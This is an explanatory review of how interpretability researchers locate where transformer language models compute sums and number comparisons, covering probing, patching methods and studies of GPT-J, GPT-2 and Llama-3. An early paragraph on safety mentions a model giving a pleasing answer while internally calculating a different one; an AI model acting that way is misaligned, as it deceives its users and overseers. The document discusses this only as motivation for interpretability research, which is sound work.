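# Localising numerical computation within transformer language models

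## Where a computation can sit in a transformer, and how it is looked for

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Given the prompt "42+20=", a current model puts nearly all the probability on 62, in one pass through the network and without writing out any steps. Localising this computation means finding which layers carry it out, at which positions in the prompt, and, in the finest-grained studies, which individual units are involved.

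This work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal operations produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length. Arithmetic is convenient to study because every prompt has a known answer, and an experimenter can change one operand thousands of times while keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Researchers can also write out the candidate algorithms before examining the model: column addition with carries, a memorised table, or the addition of angles on a circle, as on a clock face.

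Locating these computations also matters for safety, because people check AI systems largely by reading what the systems write, and a computation that starts and finishes inside one pass leaves nothing to read. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the hope of detecting a model that gives a pleasing answer while internally calculating a different one. Barez and colleagues, however, consider it unclear whether present methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. Researchers can at least try the methods on small sums, where they already know the answers.

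### The grid of layers and positions

A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or groups of digits. If the model's vocabulary has a token for every number up to 999, "42+20=" becomes four tokens, "42", "+", "20" and "=", each occupying one token position. The model keeps a vector for each position, often several thousand numbers long, and updates it layer by layer. This gives a grid with one column per position and one row per layer. With 32 layers and four tokens, the grid has 128 cells, and locating the sum means identifying which of those cells it arises in.

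Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the vector at a position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer computes something from it and adds the outcome back, and whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. Write h(ℓ, t) for the state at position t after layer ℓ. Then, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation,

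h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + a(ℓ, t) + m(ℓ, t)

where a is the contribution of attention and m that of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), the feed-forward part of the layer.

Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position t, each head computes weights A(t, s) over the positions s that it may read, and the weights add up to one. The head's output is the weighted sum

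Σ A(t, s) · V h(ℓ−1, s)

with V a fixed matrix that selects what to copy. A head at "=" that puts most of its weight on "42" thereby writes something about 42 into the last column. The MLP, by contrast, works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a nonlinear function of the state at that position, which gives a single number, and adds that multiple of its own fixed output vector to the stream. Elhage and colleagues note that one MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

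Attention mostly moves information between token positions, and MLPs mostly transform the information at each position. However, attention weights depend nonlinearly on the hidden states, so an attention head could in principle do part of the arithmetic.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the state at the final position by the unembedding matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. The first token of the answer to "42+20=" therefore comes from the state at "=", the last token. Anything computed at another position can reach this one only through attention.

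Small differences in architecture affect where a computation can sit. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) gives layer equations for GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in which attention and the MLP both start from h(ℓ−1, t), so the first layer's MLP at "=" does not yet have access to 42. In the more common sequential design, the MLP starts from the stream after attention has added to it, so the first layer's MLP could already combine the two operands.

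### How numbers become tokens

The four-column grid holds only for some models. Most tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, are built by byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair in a large body of text into a new token. Without special rules for numbers, which ones get their own token is accidental. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) points out that 710 may have its own token while 711 has none, and reports that GPT-3, GPT-J, OLMo and Claude 2.1 use such vocabularies. Llama 1 and 2, Mistral and PaLM give every digit its own token. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have a token for every string of one to three digits and split longer numbers into threes from the left.

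Newer models still differ in how they tokenise numbers. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use single digits, while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight models have tokens for all numbers of up to three digits. Gemma's tokeniser breaks "42" into several tokens (Zhang and Wang, 2026, *When Attribution Patching Lies*), so Gemma does not suit experiments that need a two-digit number in one position.

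With one token per digit, the running example has six columns, "4", "2", "+", "2", "0" and "=". A Llama-3 model must produce 62 at "=", because 62 is one token. A Qwen model needs only the "6" there and produces the "2" in a second pass, after the "6" is appended to the prompt. The leading digit still depends on whether the units carry. For "47+25=" it is 7, although 4 and 2 add up to 6.

When a long number is split into tokens from the left, a digit's place value depends on the number's length. *IGC* (2025), which proposes building a calculator into Llama 3.1 8B, identifies this as an obstacle in that model. Singh and Strouse tested the effect on GPT-3.5 with addends of seven to nine digits. The model splits the addend 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and the eight-digit answer 11831536 into 118, 315 and 36, so the answer's tokens do not line up with the addend's. Accuracy was 75.6% with this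 grouping and 97.8% when inserted commas forced grouping from the right. In a separate set of problems whose answer was longer than both addends, accuracy with left grouping fell to 8.25%. Researchers who want to localise a sum usually avoid the problem by choosing numbers that fill one token each. Stolfo and colleagues, for instance, mostly used integers from 1 to 300, because GPT-J's tokeniser splits larger ones.

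### What the causal mask rules out

The models discussed here are decoder-only transformers, trained to predict the next token. During training, no position may use information from later positions, so a causal mask sets every attention weight A(t, s) with s later than t to zero. This mask restricts where 62 can be, and no experiment is needed to show it.

In every layer ℓ, the state h(ℓ, t) depends only on tokens 1 to t. This follows by induction. Before the first layer, h(0, t) depends only on the token at position t. If each state h(ℓ−1, s) depends only on tokens 1 to s, then h(ℓ, t) depends only on tokens 1 to t, because attention in layer ℓ combines states from positions 1 to t and the MLP uses only the state at position t.

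The states at "42" and at "+" are therefore identical in "42+20=" and "42+35=". A computed result, as the term is used here, changes with both operands, so no position before "20" can hold 62 as a computed result, in any layer or at any model size. Those positions can hold anything that follows from the text so far, such as the tens digit of 42, the fact that an addition is under way, or even a guess. If the prompt opened with a column of sums that all ended in "+20=", the state at "+" might well contain 62 as a prediction, but it would contain the same 62 if the next token turned out to be 35.

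If the tokeniser splits numbers into single digits, the argument applies to each digit separately. In 42+20, the state at the "2" of "20" can already contain the partial sum of the tens, 4+2=6, but the full sum, 62, can appear only from the "0" onwards.

Two edges of the grid can also be excluded. Nothing at "20" or "=" can depend on 42 until the first attention layer has run, and the last layer's output at "20" cannot affect the first answer token because no later attention layer can carry it to "=". This leaves nearly every layer at those two positions as a possible site, and the mask does not favour any of them. Summaries of influence don't identify the location either. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the layers' attention matrices to estimate how much each input token affects the end of the prompt, not where two tokens combine. Experiments are needed to narrow the location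 further.

### Reading a state

The gentler methods leave the run untouched and ask what an internal state contains. A probe is a small model trained for the purpose. To look for the sum at one site (a layer and a token position, and where specified a component such as a head or a neuron), a researcher collects h(ℓ, t) for many prompts and fits

estimated sum = w · h(ℓ, t) + b

by choosing the vector w and the number b that give the smallest squared error. The researcher then tests the fit on sums that played no part in it.

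A linear probe of this kind can read a sum from a state even when the model hasn't computed it. Suppose the state at "=" contains 42 and 20, each readable with its own vector, and the model hasn't yet added them. A probe that uses the sum of those two vectors will output 62, because the probe itself does the addition. This is less of a problem when probing for a product or a digit of the answer, because neither is a linear function of the operands.

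The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own output step to an intermediate state,

scores = U · norm(h(ℓ, t))

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm the final layer normalisation, and shows which token the state would favour if the model stopped there. At "=" one might see no number at all in the early layers, then various two-digit numbers, then "62". In a single-digit model the lens at "=" would show "6" at best. Early layers often give gibberish, because their states are not yet in the format that the output step expects. The tuned lens, as van Duijn and colleagues explain, deals with this by learning a separate linear correction for every layer, trained to match the model's final output. With either lens, a missing "62" is weak evidence that the sum is missing.

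A probe can also read a quantity that the model doesn't use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found this in a 12-layer vision transformer (a transformer whose tokens are pieces of an image) that they fine-tuned to count up to ten shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the count from the pieces that contained shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing those states left the model's answer unchanged. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but replacing the states changed the answer. Their evidence comes from one model and 20 image pairs. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result in a language model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, after breaking a true/false probe into smaller features and removing them in groups. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, against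 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random ones.

### Changing a state

To learn what the model uses, researchers interfere with the run. Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with its average over many prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, find the average slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning inside the network. Barez and colleagues turn the outcome into a score. With M for a measure of performance, averaged over prompts,

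necessity = 1 − M(site ablated) / M(intact model)

and, when everything except a chosen set of components is ablated,

sufficiency = M(only the set active) / M(intact model).

Such a set, with the connections between its members, is a circuit. The second ratio is one way to measure a circuit's faithfulness, which is how well the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Studies differ in the measure they use.

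Ablating an MLP at "=" removes everything that MLP contributed there, which may include information that the prompt is arithmetic or that a number should come next. Activation patching is more selective. The experimenter runs the model on a source prompt and saves an internal state, then runs it on a second prompt, the base, and replaces the corresponding state with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual. Because "13+20=" and "42+20=" differ only in the first operand, a patch between them can reveal only sites affected by that difference.

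A patch can replace the whole residual stream at one position, the output of one head or MLP, a single neuron, or a learned subspace. Subspace patches have a known hazard. They can change the output through a route the model does not itself use, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. In path patching, the change reaches only one chosen later component, so a researcher can test a single connection.

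Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching. Noising puts a state from a corrupted prompt into a clean run to see what breaks, which tests whether a site is necessary. Denoising puts a clean state into a corrupted run to see what recovers, which tests whether a site is sufficient. If an output needs two components together, restoring either one alone does not recover it, so only noising finds both. If either component is enough, breaking one leaves the output intact, but denoising finds them. This second case occurs in practice because models often contain backup components that take over when the usual one fails. In one study Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

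They also recommend measuring the effect as a difference between two logits, since layers add to logits roughly linearly. The same addition of 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. The common score for a patch is

recovery = [M(patched) − M(base)] / [M(source) − M(base)]

which is 0 when the patch does nothing and 1 when it moves the output all the way to the source's answer. Values outside that range do occur.

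### One patch, worked by hand

We first run the model on "13+20=", whose answer is 33, and save the state at the last token, "=", after layer ℓ. We then run it on "42+20=" and, after layer ℓ, overwrite the state at "=" with the saved one. The states at "42", "+" and "20" don't change, so later attention layers can still get 42 from them.

If the output is 33, then by layer ℓ the last token's state already held the information the model uses from the first operand, and the later layers did not retrieve 42. The patch does not show whether the sum was complete at that point, because the state might have held 33, or it might have held 13 and 20, with the addition still to be done.

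If the output is 62, the overwritten state carried no decisive information about the first operand. Either the information had not arrived by layer ℓ and later attention layers fetched 42 from its own column, or those layers replaced the information the state did hold.

An output of 32 or 63 takes one digit from each run, which would suggest that the model handles tens and units by separate routes and has finished only one of them at layer ℓ. A number unrelated to either sum, or no number at all, more likely means that the patch broke the model by creating a combination of states that never occurs in normal use.

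Before the first layer, the state at "=" is the same in both runs, so the patch does nothing and the output is 62. After the last layer, the patched state alone determines the output, which must be 33. The answer therefore switches somewhere in between in every model that gets both sums right, so the informative results are the layer at which it switches and how sharply it does so. Suppose the logit of 33 minus the logit of 62 is −8 in the base run, +8 in the source run and +4 after a patch at some layer. The recovery at that layer is (4 − (−8)) / (8 − (−8)) = 12/16, or 0.75. The logit of 33 is worth checking separately to confirm that it rose, because a patch that merely damages the model also lowers the logit of 62 and so increases the difference.

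Putting the same saved state into a second base prompt, "42+35=", whose answer is 77, gives more information. An output of 48 would mean that only the 13 had arrived by layer ℓ and that the model retrieved the 35 later. An output of 62 would mean that only the 20 had arrived, and 77 would mean that neither had. An output of 33 would mean that either both operands or their sum had arrived.

### Estimating many patches at once

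Exact patching takes one run per site and prompt. For 128 cells that is easy. For every neuron in a large model, over hundreds of prompts, it is not, and attribution patching offers a shortcut. Let a be the activation at a site in the base run and a′ its value in the source run. The estimate is

effect ≈ ∇M(a) · (a′ − a)

that is, the gradient of the measure with respect to the activation, multiplied by the change that the patch would make. One backward pass through the network gives this gradient for all sites together.

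The estimate assumes that the rest of the network responds linearly. Zhang and Wang checked it against exact patching in 14 combinations of model and task. On the five components with the largest true effects, the mean error ranged from 7% to 69% of the spread of true effects. For comparisons between two-digit numbers, it was 44% in GPT-2 and about 20% in Llama-3.1-8B. In a GPT-2 task about names, the estimate ranked one attention head 27th that exact patching ranked seventh. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, had already traced some misses of this kind to saturated attention. When a head puts almost all its weight on one token, small changes hardly move that weight, so the gradient is close to zero even though a full swap could redirect the head entirely.

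Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample exactly and use the errors in the estimates for that sample to adjust the other estimates. This cut the error by 17% to 26% on Gemma-2-9B at equal computing time, but most of the error remained. A neuron ranking based only on gradients is best treated as a shortlist for exact patching.

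### Four meanings of "computed here"

These methods support different conclusions, and "the sum is computed here" can mean any of four things. The first is that 62 can be read from the site with a probe or a lens. The second is that the site is necessary, so the model fails without it. The third is that the site is sufficient, so copying in its state from another prompt makes the model give that prompt's answer. The fourth is that the site takes in the operands, 42 and 20, and produces their sum, 62.

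Only the last of these is computation in the ordinary sense, and the running example shows that the others can hold where the computation doesn't happen. The input vector for the token "42" is necessary for the answer, but the causal mask prevents it from containing the sum. The last token's state after the final layer is readable, necessary and sufficient, but it would be all three even if the model had finished adding ten layers earlier. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that a module may look critical under patching because it gathers or amplifies signals from earlier modules, while the capability itself lies elsewhere.

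Showing that a component transforms information requires comparing what enters it with what leaves it. One control changes the operands but keeps the result fixed. Stolfo and colleagues pair questions such as the sum of 25 and 7 with the sum of 14 and 18, both 32. The running example "37+25=" could be paired with "42+20=", which also gives 62. If a component's output carries only the result, patching it from the first run into the second should have little effect, because the result is the same in both. If the output carries one operand, patching it should still disturb the answer, because it leaves the model with a mismatched pair, such as 37 and 20. However, the control cannot distinguish a state that holds the result from one that holds both operands, not yet added, because 37 and 25 also make 62. It therefore works best on single components, whose outputs carry part of the information,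 and less well on the whole residual stream at "=".

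## The first causal experiments: sums in GPT-J and year comparisons in GPT-2

Later work on where language models calculate builds on two preprints from May 2023. Stolfo and colleagues patched activations in four models on short arithmetic questions. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, traced how GPT-2, a much smaller model, picks a year later than a given one. The models are weak by present standards, and GPT-J, the first study's main subject, answered only 69.3% of its addition questions correctly. Both studies place the calculation in later-layer MLPs at the last token.

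### Patching GPT-J one block at a time

Stolfo and colleagues wrote questions in six forms for each of the four basic operations, from "How much is 42 plus 20?" to "42 + 20 =", and put two solved examples of the same operation before each question. For each form and operation they drew 50 pairs of questions that differed only in the operands, for a total of 1,200 pairs. They then copied the output of a single MLP, or of a whole attention block, from the model's run on the first question into its run on the second, and repeated this for every layer and position. This changes less than replacing the whole residual stream, because the contributions of earlier layers at that position stay in place.

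Let r be the answer to the source question and r′ the answer to the base question. P is a probability in the normal base run and P* the same probability after the patch. The score, called the indirect effect, is

IE = ½ · [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

The first term is the relative gain of the source's answer, and the second is the relative loss of the base's answer. "Indirect" comes from causal mediation analysis, where it means the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable, here the patched block.

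Suppose the source is "13+25=", the base is "42+20=", and a patch raises the probability of 38 from 0.001 to 0.021 while lowering that of 62 from 0.70 to 0.60. The first term is 20, the second is about 0.17, and the indirect effect is about 10. If 38 had started at 0.01 and gained the same 0.02, the indirect effect would be about 1. The score therefore depends heavily on how unlikely the source's answer was before the patch. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-J in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) and found that dividing by this small initial probability usually dominates the score and exaggerates the peak. They still found the peak, and Stolfo and colleagues found the same sites with a score based on log probabilities, so the locations are more trustworthy than the heights.

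### From the operands to the last token

Effects were high in the first layer's MLP at the two operands, as expected, since only those tokens differ between the questions. At the last token, effects were high for attention in layers 11 to 18, peaking at layer 13, and for the MLPs around layer 20. Stolfo and colleagues proposed that early MLPs process the numbers at their own positions, attention carries the information to the last token, and later MLPs there produce the result. When they changed the operation instead of the operands, for example from the sum of 11 and 7 to their product, effects were high at the same last-token sites.

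Their main test of this account was the same-result control, which changes the operands but not the answer. To compare the two conditions they computed a relative importance for the MLPs at the last token in the second half of the layers:

RI = Σ log(IE + 1) over these MLPs / Σ log(IE + 1) over all MLPs

The denominator covers every position in the prompt. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model and questions | RI, results differ | RI, same result |
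|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, numerals | 40.2 | 4.4 |
| GPT-J, number words | 27.8 | 4.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 43.2 | 5.8 |
| LLaMA 7B | 36.1 | 7.5 |
| Goat (LLaMA fine-tuned on arithmetic) | 33.5 | 7.4 |
| Pythia 2.8B, three operands | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| The same after fine-tuning | 24.7 | 13.6 |

For the two LLaMA models, whose tokeniser splits numbers into digits, the study used only single-digit results.

In pairs with the same result, the late MLPs had a much smaller effect, which suggests that their outputs carry the result. The effect of attention did not change in this way and still peaked at layer 13, so attention outputs seem to carry the operands. The largest remaining MLP effects at the last token were at layers 14 to 18 instead of 19 and 20. Patches at layers 19 and 20 tended to correct wrong answers, while patches a few layers earlier tended to make correct answers wrong. This is consistent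 with the earlier MLPs still handling operands.

Part of the drop comes from the formula. If r and r′ are the same number and x is P*(r)/P(r), the indirect effect reduces to (x − 1)²/(2x). A patch that lowers the probability of r by a tenth then scores under 0.006, so moderate effects score close to zero. The log-probability score doesn't shrink moderate effects in this way, and Stolfo and colleagues report that it led to the same conclusions.

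Pythia answered 0.9% of the three-operand questions correctly before a short fine-tuning and 39.7% afterwards. The late MLP site, which was absent before fine-tuning, also appeared. The same-result control gave a less clear result here, because the relative importance fell only by about half.

### Retrieving a number, recalling a fact

Stolfo and colleagues tested whether GPT-J's late MLPs simply prepare any number for output. They used questions such as "Paul has 5 apples and 8 pens. How many pens does Paul have?", which need a number but no calculation. GPT-J got 86.7% of them right, and the relative importance of the late MLPs was 8.7%, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic. For factual questions, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the figure was 4.2%, and the strongest effects were in early MLPs at the position of the question's subject.

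They also patched the 4,096 output dimensions of layer 19's MLP one at a time and compared the 400 most influential for each task. Arithmetic with numerals and arithmetic with number words shared half of these dimensions. Arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22% to 23%, while arithmetic and factual recall shared 9% to 10%, the overlap expected from two random rankings. They call these dimensions neurons, but each MLP neuron writes to all of them. The overlap therefore shows that the tasks affect different parts of the MLP's output, but gives little evidence about which neurons each task uses.

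### Path patching and the year comparison

Hanna and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Their prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", with 120 nouns used in place of "war". They chose years that the tokeniser splits into two pairs of digits, so the next token should be a two-digit number above 32. Because many answers are correct, they measured the total probability of the years above the start year minus the total for all other years. This difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 prompts.

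The corrupted prompts replace the last two digits of the start year with 01. A component that normally promotes years after 32 will promote years after 01 if it gets its input from a corrupted prompt, and many of those years are wrong for the original prompt.

An ordinary patch on MLP 10 changes the final output directly, but it also changes what MLP 11 receives. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small chooses between names, introduced path patching, which separates these two routes. To test the connection from a head h to a later component r, the experimenter first runs the original and corrupted prompts and saves the activations. The experimenter then runs the original prompt again with h set to its corrupted value and all other heads held at their original values, and records what r would receive or compute. In the last run, the experimenter sets only r to the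 recorded value and lets everything after it compute normally, so any change in the output must have come through the connection from h to r.

In that version the MLPs are recomputed rather than held fixed, so a path from h through an MLP to r still counts as direct. Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP as its own component, which let them separate the two effects of MLP 10. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general way to state and test claims about location.

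They searched backwards from the output. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 1 in layer 9 had the strongest direct effects on it (layers and heads are counted from zero). Attention has to bring the "32" to the last token, so they also patched the paths into the MLPs and found six more heads, in layers 5 to 8. The circuit consists of these four MLPs and seven heads, all acting at the last token.

To measure the circuit's faithfulness, Hanna and colleagues ran the original prompt through its paths and the 01 prompt through the rest of the model. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the intact model's. When they swapped the two prompts, the score fell to −36.6%, meaning the model now gave more probability to years that were too early. They then traced the heads' input back to the start year's position, where it depended mainly on MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0. With these components added, the circuit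 still scored 71.5%.

Applying the logit lens to single components showed that the heads, which attend to "32", produce output favouring the token "32" itself. The outputs of MLPs 9 and 10 favour the years above 32, and MLP 11's favours roughly the first fifty of those years. These MLPs turn a start year into a range of later years, which is closer to showing a computation than anything in the GPT-J study. MLP 8's output still favours the start year, and it works mostly through later MLPs. Patching its direct path to the model's output lowered performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs lowered it by 39%. For MLP 10 the drops were 56% and 16%.

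No single neuron in MLP 10 performs the comparison, because a neuron's output vector is fixed and the boundary between wrong and right years depends on the start year. Most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect when patched, and the ten most important together produced a rough version of the comparison. Later studies of addition in larger models also found neurons that each implement only part of a rule.

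The internal states also lie along a curve ordered by start year. The curve looks like a natural basis for comparing numbers, but removing the dimensions that contain it barely changed the model's behaviour. The model still scored 64.7% after all the start-year information that a linear probe could read was erased from the heads' outputs.

The same circuit handles some other prompts, recovering 98.8% of performance on sentences like "The war started in the year 1732 and ended in the year 17" and 88.9% on price ranges. But the same components also lead GPT-2 to predict later years for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the year should be earlier. Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism falls between memorisation and a general ability to compare numbers.

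*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports somewhat similar results. Goodfire trained a substitute for GPT-2's MLPs in which only a few of many features are active at a time. Some features favoured large numbers, much as the neurons in MLP 10 do. Others looked more like entries in a table, such as one that contributed only when the start year ended in 11. But Goodfire selected all the features using a single prompt, with the year 1711, so a broader selection might look less like a table.

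### Source or relay

The main objection to both studies is that patching can make a component look critical when it only relays a result. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Restoring the neuron's output is enough to restore the answer, because that output comes from a run in which every earlier component worked properly. The patch would give the same result if an earlier layer had combined the words and the neuron only relayed the outcome.

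In GPT-J, the objection is that the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 might amplify or reformat a sum that earlier layers had already computed. The same-result control counts against this, since the earlier blocks appear to transmit operands. But the control can misclassify a step of the calculation as an operand. For example, 37+25 and 42+20 both equal 62, but only the first requires a carry from the units. A block that computed the carry would have different outputs for the two questions, so the control would class it with the blocks that transmit operands, even though it did part of the addition. Later experiments on Llama-3 test more directly how much of a sum the model computes at the last token.

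Path patching helps with one form of the problem. It can distinguish cases where component A affects the output only through B from cases where A affects it directly and B boosts the signal, which look the same under ordinary patching. Hanna and colleagues used it to distinguish the role of MLP 8 from that of MLP 10. Some doubt remains about MLP 10 because it receives the output of MLP 9, which already favours the later years, so part of what MLP 10 adds may be amplification.

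The way a prompt is corrupted also affects an experiment's results. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2's heads on the year task, first using 01 as the replacement year and then adding random noise to the start year's input vector. With logit difference as the metric, each method identified five helpful heads, of which four found with 01 and two found with noise belong to Hanna and colleagues' circuit. With probability as the metric, the 01 prompts identified three heads, all in the circuit, and noise identified seven, five of them in the circuit. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing tokens because noise puts the model into states that never occur in normal use. In GPT-J, replacing tokens gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did for addition and subtraction, but the choice hardly mattered for multiplication.

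Even a natural replacement has side effects. The heads in the year circuit attend little to a start year ending in 01, so the corrupted prompt changes how much they attend to the year as well as the information they take from it. The century and the noun stay the same, so the experiment cannot find components that respond only to those.

### Patching weights instead of activations

Sun and colleagues responded to the relay objection in 2026 with weight patching, which copies a component's parameters instead of its output. It needs two models with the same architecture, a base model and a version with further training that has more of some ability. Both get the same prompt. The experimenter replaces the weights of one head or one neuron in the base model with those from the trained version and measures how much of the difference between the models disappears:

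effect(c) = average over prompts of [F(base with c replaced) − F(base)] / [F(trained) − F(base)]

The transplanted component receives only the signals that the base model produces. If its function is to pass on something that the base model never computes, the transplant should have little effect. A large effect suggests that the component's own weights contribute to the ability.

Sun and colleagues applied this to instruction following in pairs of Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They used six instructions, such as writing only in capitals or avoiding commas. F measured how closely an internal state matched a direction associated with the instruction. They computed that direction by averaging the difference between the trained model's states with and without the instruction.

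For the capitals instruction in the 3-billion-parameter model, activation patching ranked heads in the middle layers highest, while weight patching pointed more to neurons in early layers, and the two rankings had little in common. Removing a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little performance. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret the heads as places where the signal gathers and the neurons as its likely sources. They also traced the inputs of the 20 highest-ranked heads. In the 3-billion-parameter model, weight patching had independently selected an average of 35% of the neurons they reached across the six instructions.

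Testing every neuron in the 13-billion-parameter model with the exact method took about 20 days on three graphics cards. A gradient-based estimate took 28 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons overlapped with the exact ranking by only 49%. The exact method also replaces one component at a time, so it can miss an ability that depends on two changed components together.

The main difficulty in applying weight patching to arithmetic is that it locates what training changed. If a base model can already add but delivers the operands poorly to the components that add them, further training may improve only that delivery, and weight patching would then locate the delivery and miss the addition. Sun and colleagues did not test arithmetic, but the two versions of Pythia 2.8B in the GPT-J study, before and after fine-tuning on three-operand questions, would be a natural pair to test.

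## Sums in Llama-3: how much happens at the last token

The GPT-J experiments placed the calculation at the last token but could not rule out that part of it had already happened at other positions. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly in Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta with 32 layers, by cutting the other positions off from one another and checking whether the model could still add.

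Mamidanna and colleagues' main task was adding three numbers, as in "42+20+15=". They found that Llama-3-8B can do the whole sum at the last token, after moving all three numbers there in two layers about halfway up the network. It doesn't need to add in stages, although the causal mask would allow it to add 42 and 20 at the position of "20" and bring in the 15 later.

### Removing the operands but keeping the task

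To find out how long the positions can go without exchanging operands, one might switch off attention in the early layers. But that also removes information that is the same for every prompt, such as the fact that the prompt is an addition. Context-aware mean ablation (CAMA) removes only what depends on the particular numbers. After the first L layers, it replaces the state at each position t with

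h̃(L, t) = E[ h(L, t) | the token at t is x_t ]

where x_t is the token in the actual prompt and the average runs over prompts of the same task. At "20" in "42+20+15=", the experimenter averages over prompts that begin "7+20", "88+20" and so on. The averaged state still reflects that the token is 20 and that it is the second number in a sum, but it would be the same if the first number were 7. Later tokens cannot affect the state at "20", so the experimenter only has to vary the first operand. At "=" all three operands vary, so the average contains none of them.

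The remaining layers start from these averages. If the model still answers correctly, it can compute the sum without any operand reaching another position in the first L layers.

Mamidanna and colleagues also tried four simpler replacements: copying the input vectors past the early layers, averaging over random tokens, letting each token attend only to itself and the start of the prompt, and running each token through the layers alone. The model got no sums right with any of them. The sum therefore depends on something the early layers pass between positions, but this can be the same for every sum.

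### Restricting attention

For the later layers they used attention-based peeking (ABP), which changes the mask. Let M(t, s) be a head's raw score for position s when it reads from position t, before the softmax turns the scores into weights. The experimenter chooses a set K(t) of positions that t may read and sets

M(t, s) = −∞ for every s outside K(t)

so that those positions get a weight of zero. In the transfer layers the last token may read every position, while all other positions may read only themselves. After that, the last token may read only itself too. One exception applies throughout, because every position may also read the first token of the prompt.

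Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness as the reduced model's accuracy on prompts that the full model answers correctly. They drew the operands from 0 to 100. With CAMA on the first 15 layers, faithfulness on three-number sums stayed high, and with 16 it collapsed. Cutting the other positions off from one another in the remaining layers cost nothing. The last token then needed to read the others in only two layers, 15 and 16, counting from zero. That leaves 15 layers without any exchange of operands, two layers of transfer, and 15 layers in which the last token finishes alone. (The paper at one point gives 14 for the first stage, but its experiments use 15.)

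This reduced model reached a faithfulness of 0.995. It cannot compute 42+20 at the position of "20" or "15", because neither position receives information about the 42. If the model computes 62 at all, it must do so at the last token.

The same reduced model did less well on some other tasks:

| Task | Llama-3-8B, accuracy of full model | Llama-3-8B, faithfulness | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy of full model | Llama-3.1-8B, faithfulness |
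|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+B+C | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| A+B−C | 0.932 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.974 |
| A−B+C | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.977 | 0.967 |
| A−B−C | 0.748 | 0.995 | 0.956 | 0.983 |
| A+B | 0.962 | 0.854 | 0.953 | 0.771 |
| A−B | 0.899 | 0.987 | 0.518 | 0.889 |
| A×B | 0.937 | 0.710 | 0.737 | 0.503 |
| A÷B | 0.966 | 0.887 | 0.814 | 0.779 |

Multiplication is the clearest case where the reduced model falls short. In Llama-3.1-8B, the reduced model gets half of the products wrong that the full model gets right, so those products depend on something the restrictions remove. The low score for A−B+C in Llama-3-8B is less informative, because the full model is also wrong on 70% of those prompts.

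Oddly, adding two numbers scores lower than adding three. The form of the prompt seems to matter more than the operation, because faithfulness rose from 0.854 to 1.000 when the prompt read "The sum of 42 and 20 is". But the reduced model reached at most 0.02 on word problems about cookies and on short Python programs, although the full model answered more than 99% of them correctly. The Python prompts give the numbers first and later add them by variable name. The model probably has to link names to values before the last token can use either, and the restrictions prevent that. The result for Llama-3-8B therefore holds for plainly stated sums but not for every prompt that requires addition.

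The transfer takes more layers in older models. Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J could skip exchanging operands for only the first nine layers, and then needed seven and eight layers of transfer respectively, with faithfulness between 0.44 and 0.79. The transfer in GPT-J runs from layer 9 to layer 16. This overlaps with layers 11 to 18, where Stolfo and colleagues had found strong attention effects at the last token.

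### Why the first token has to stay

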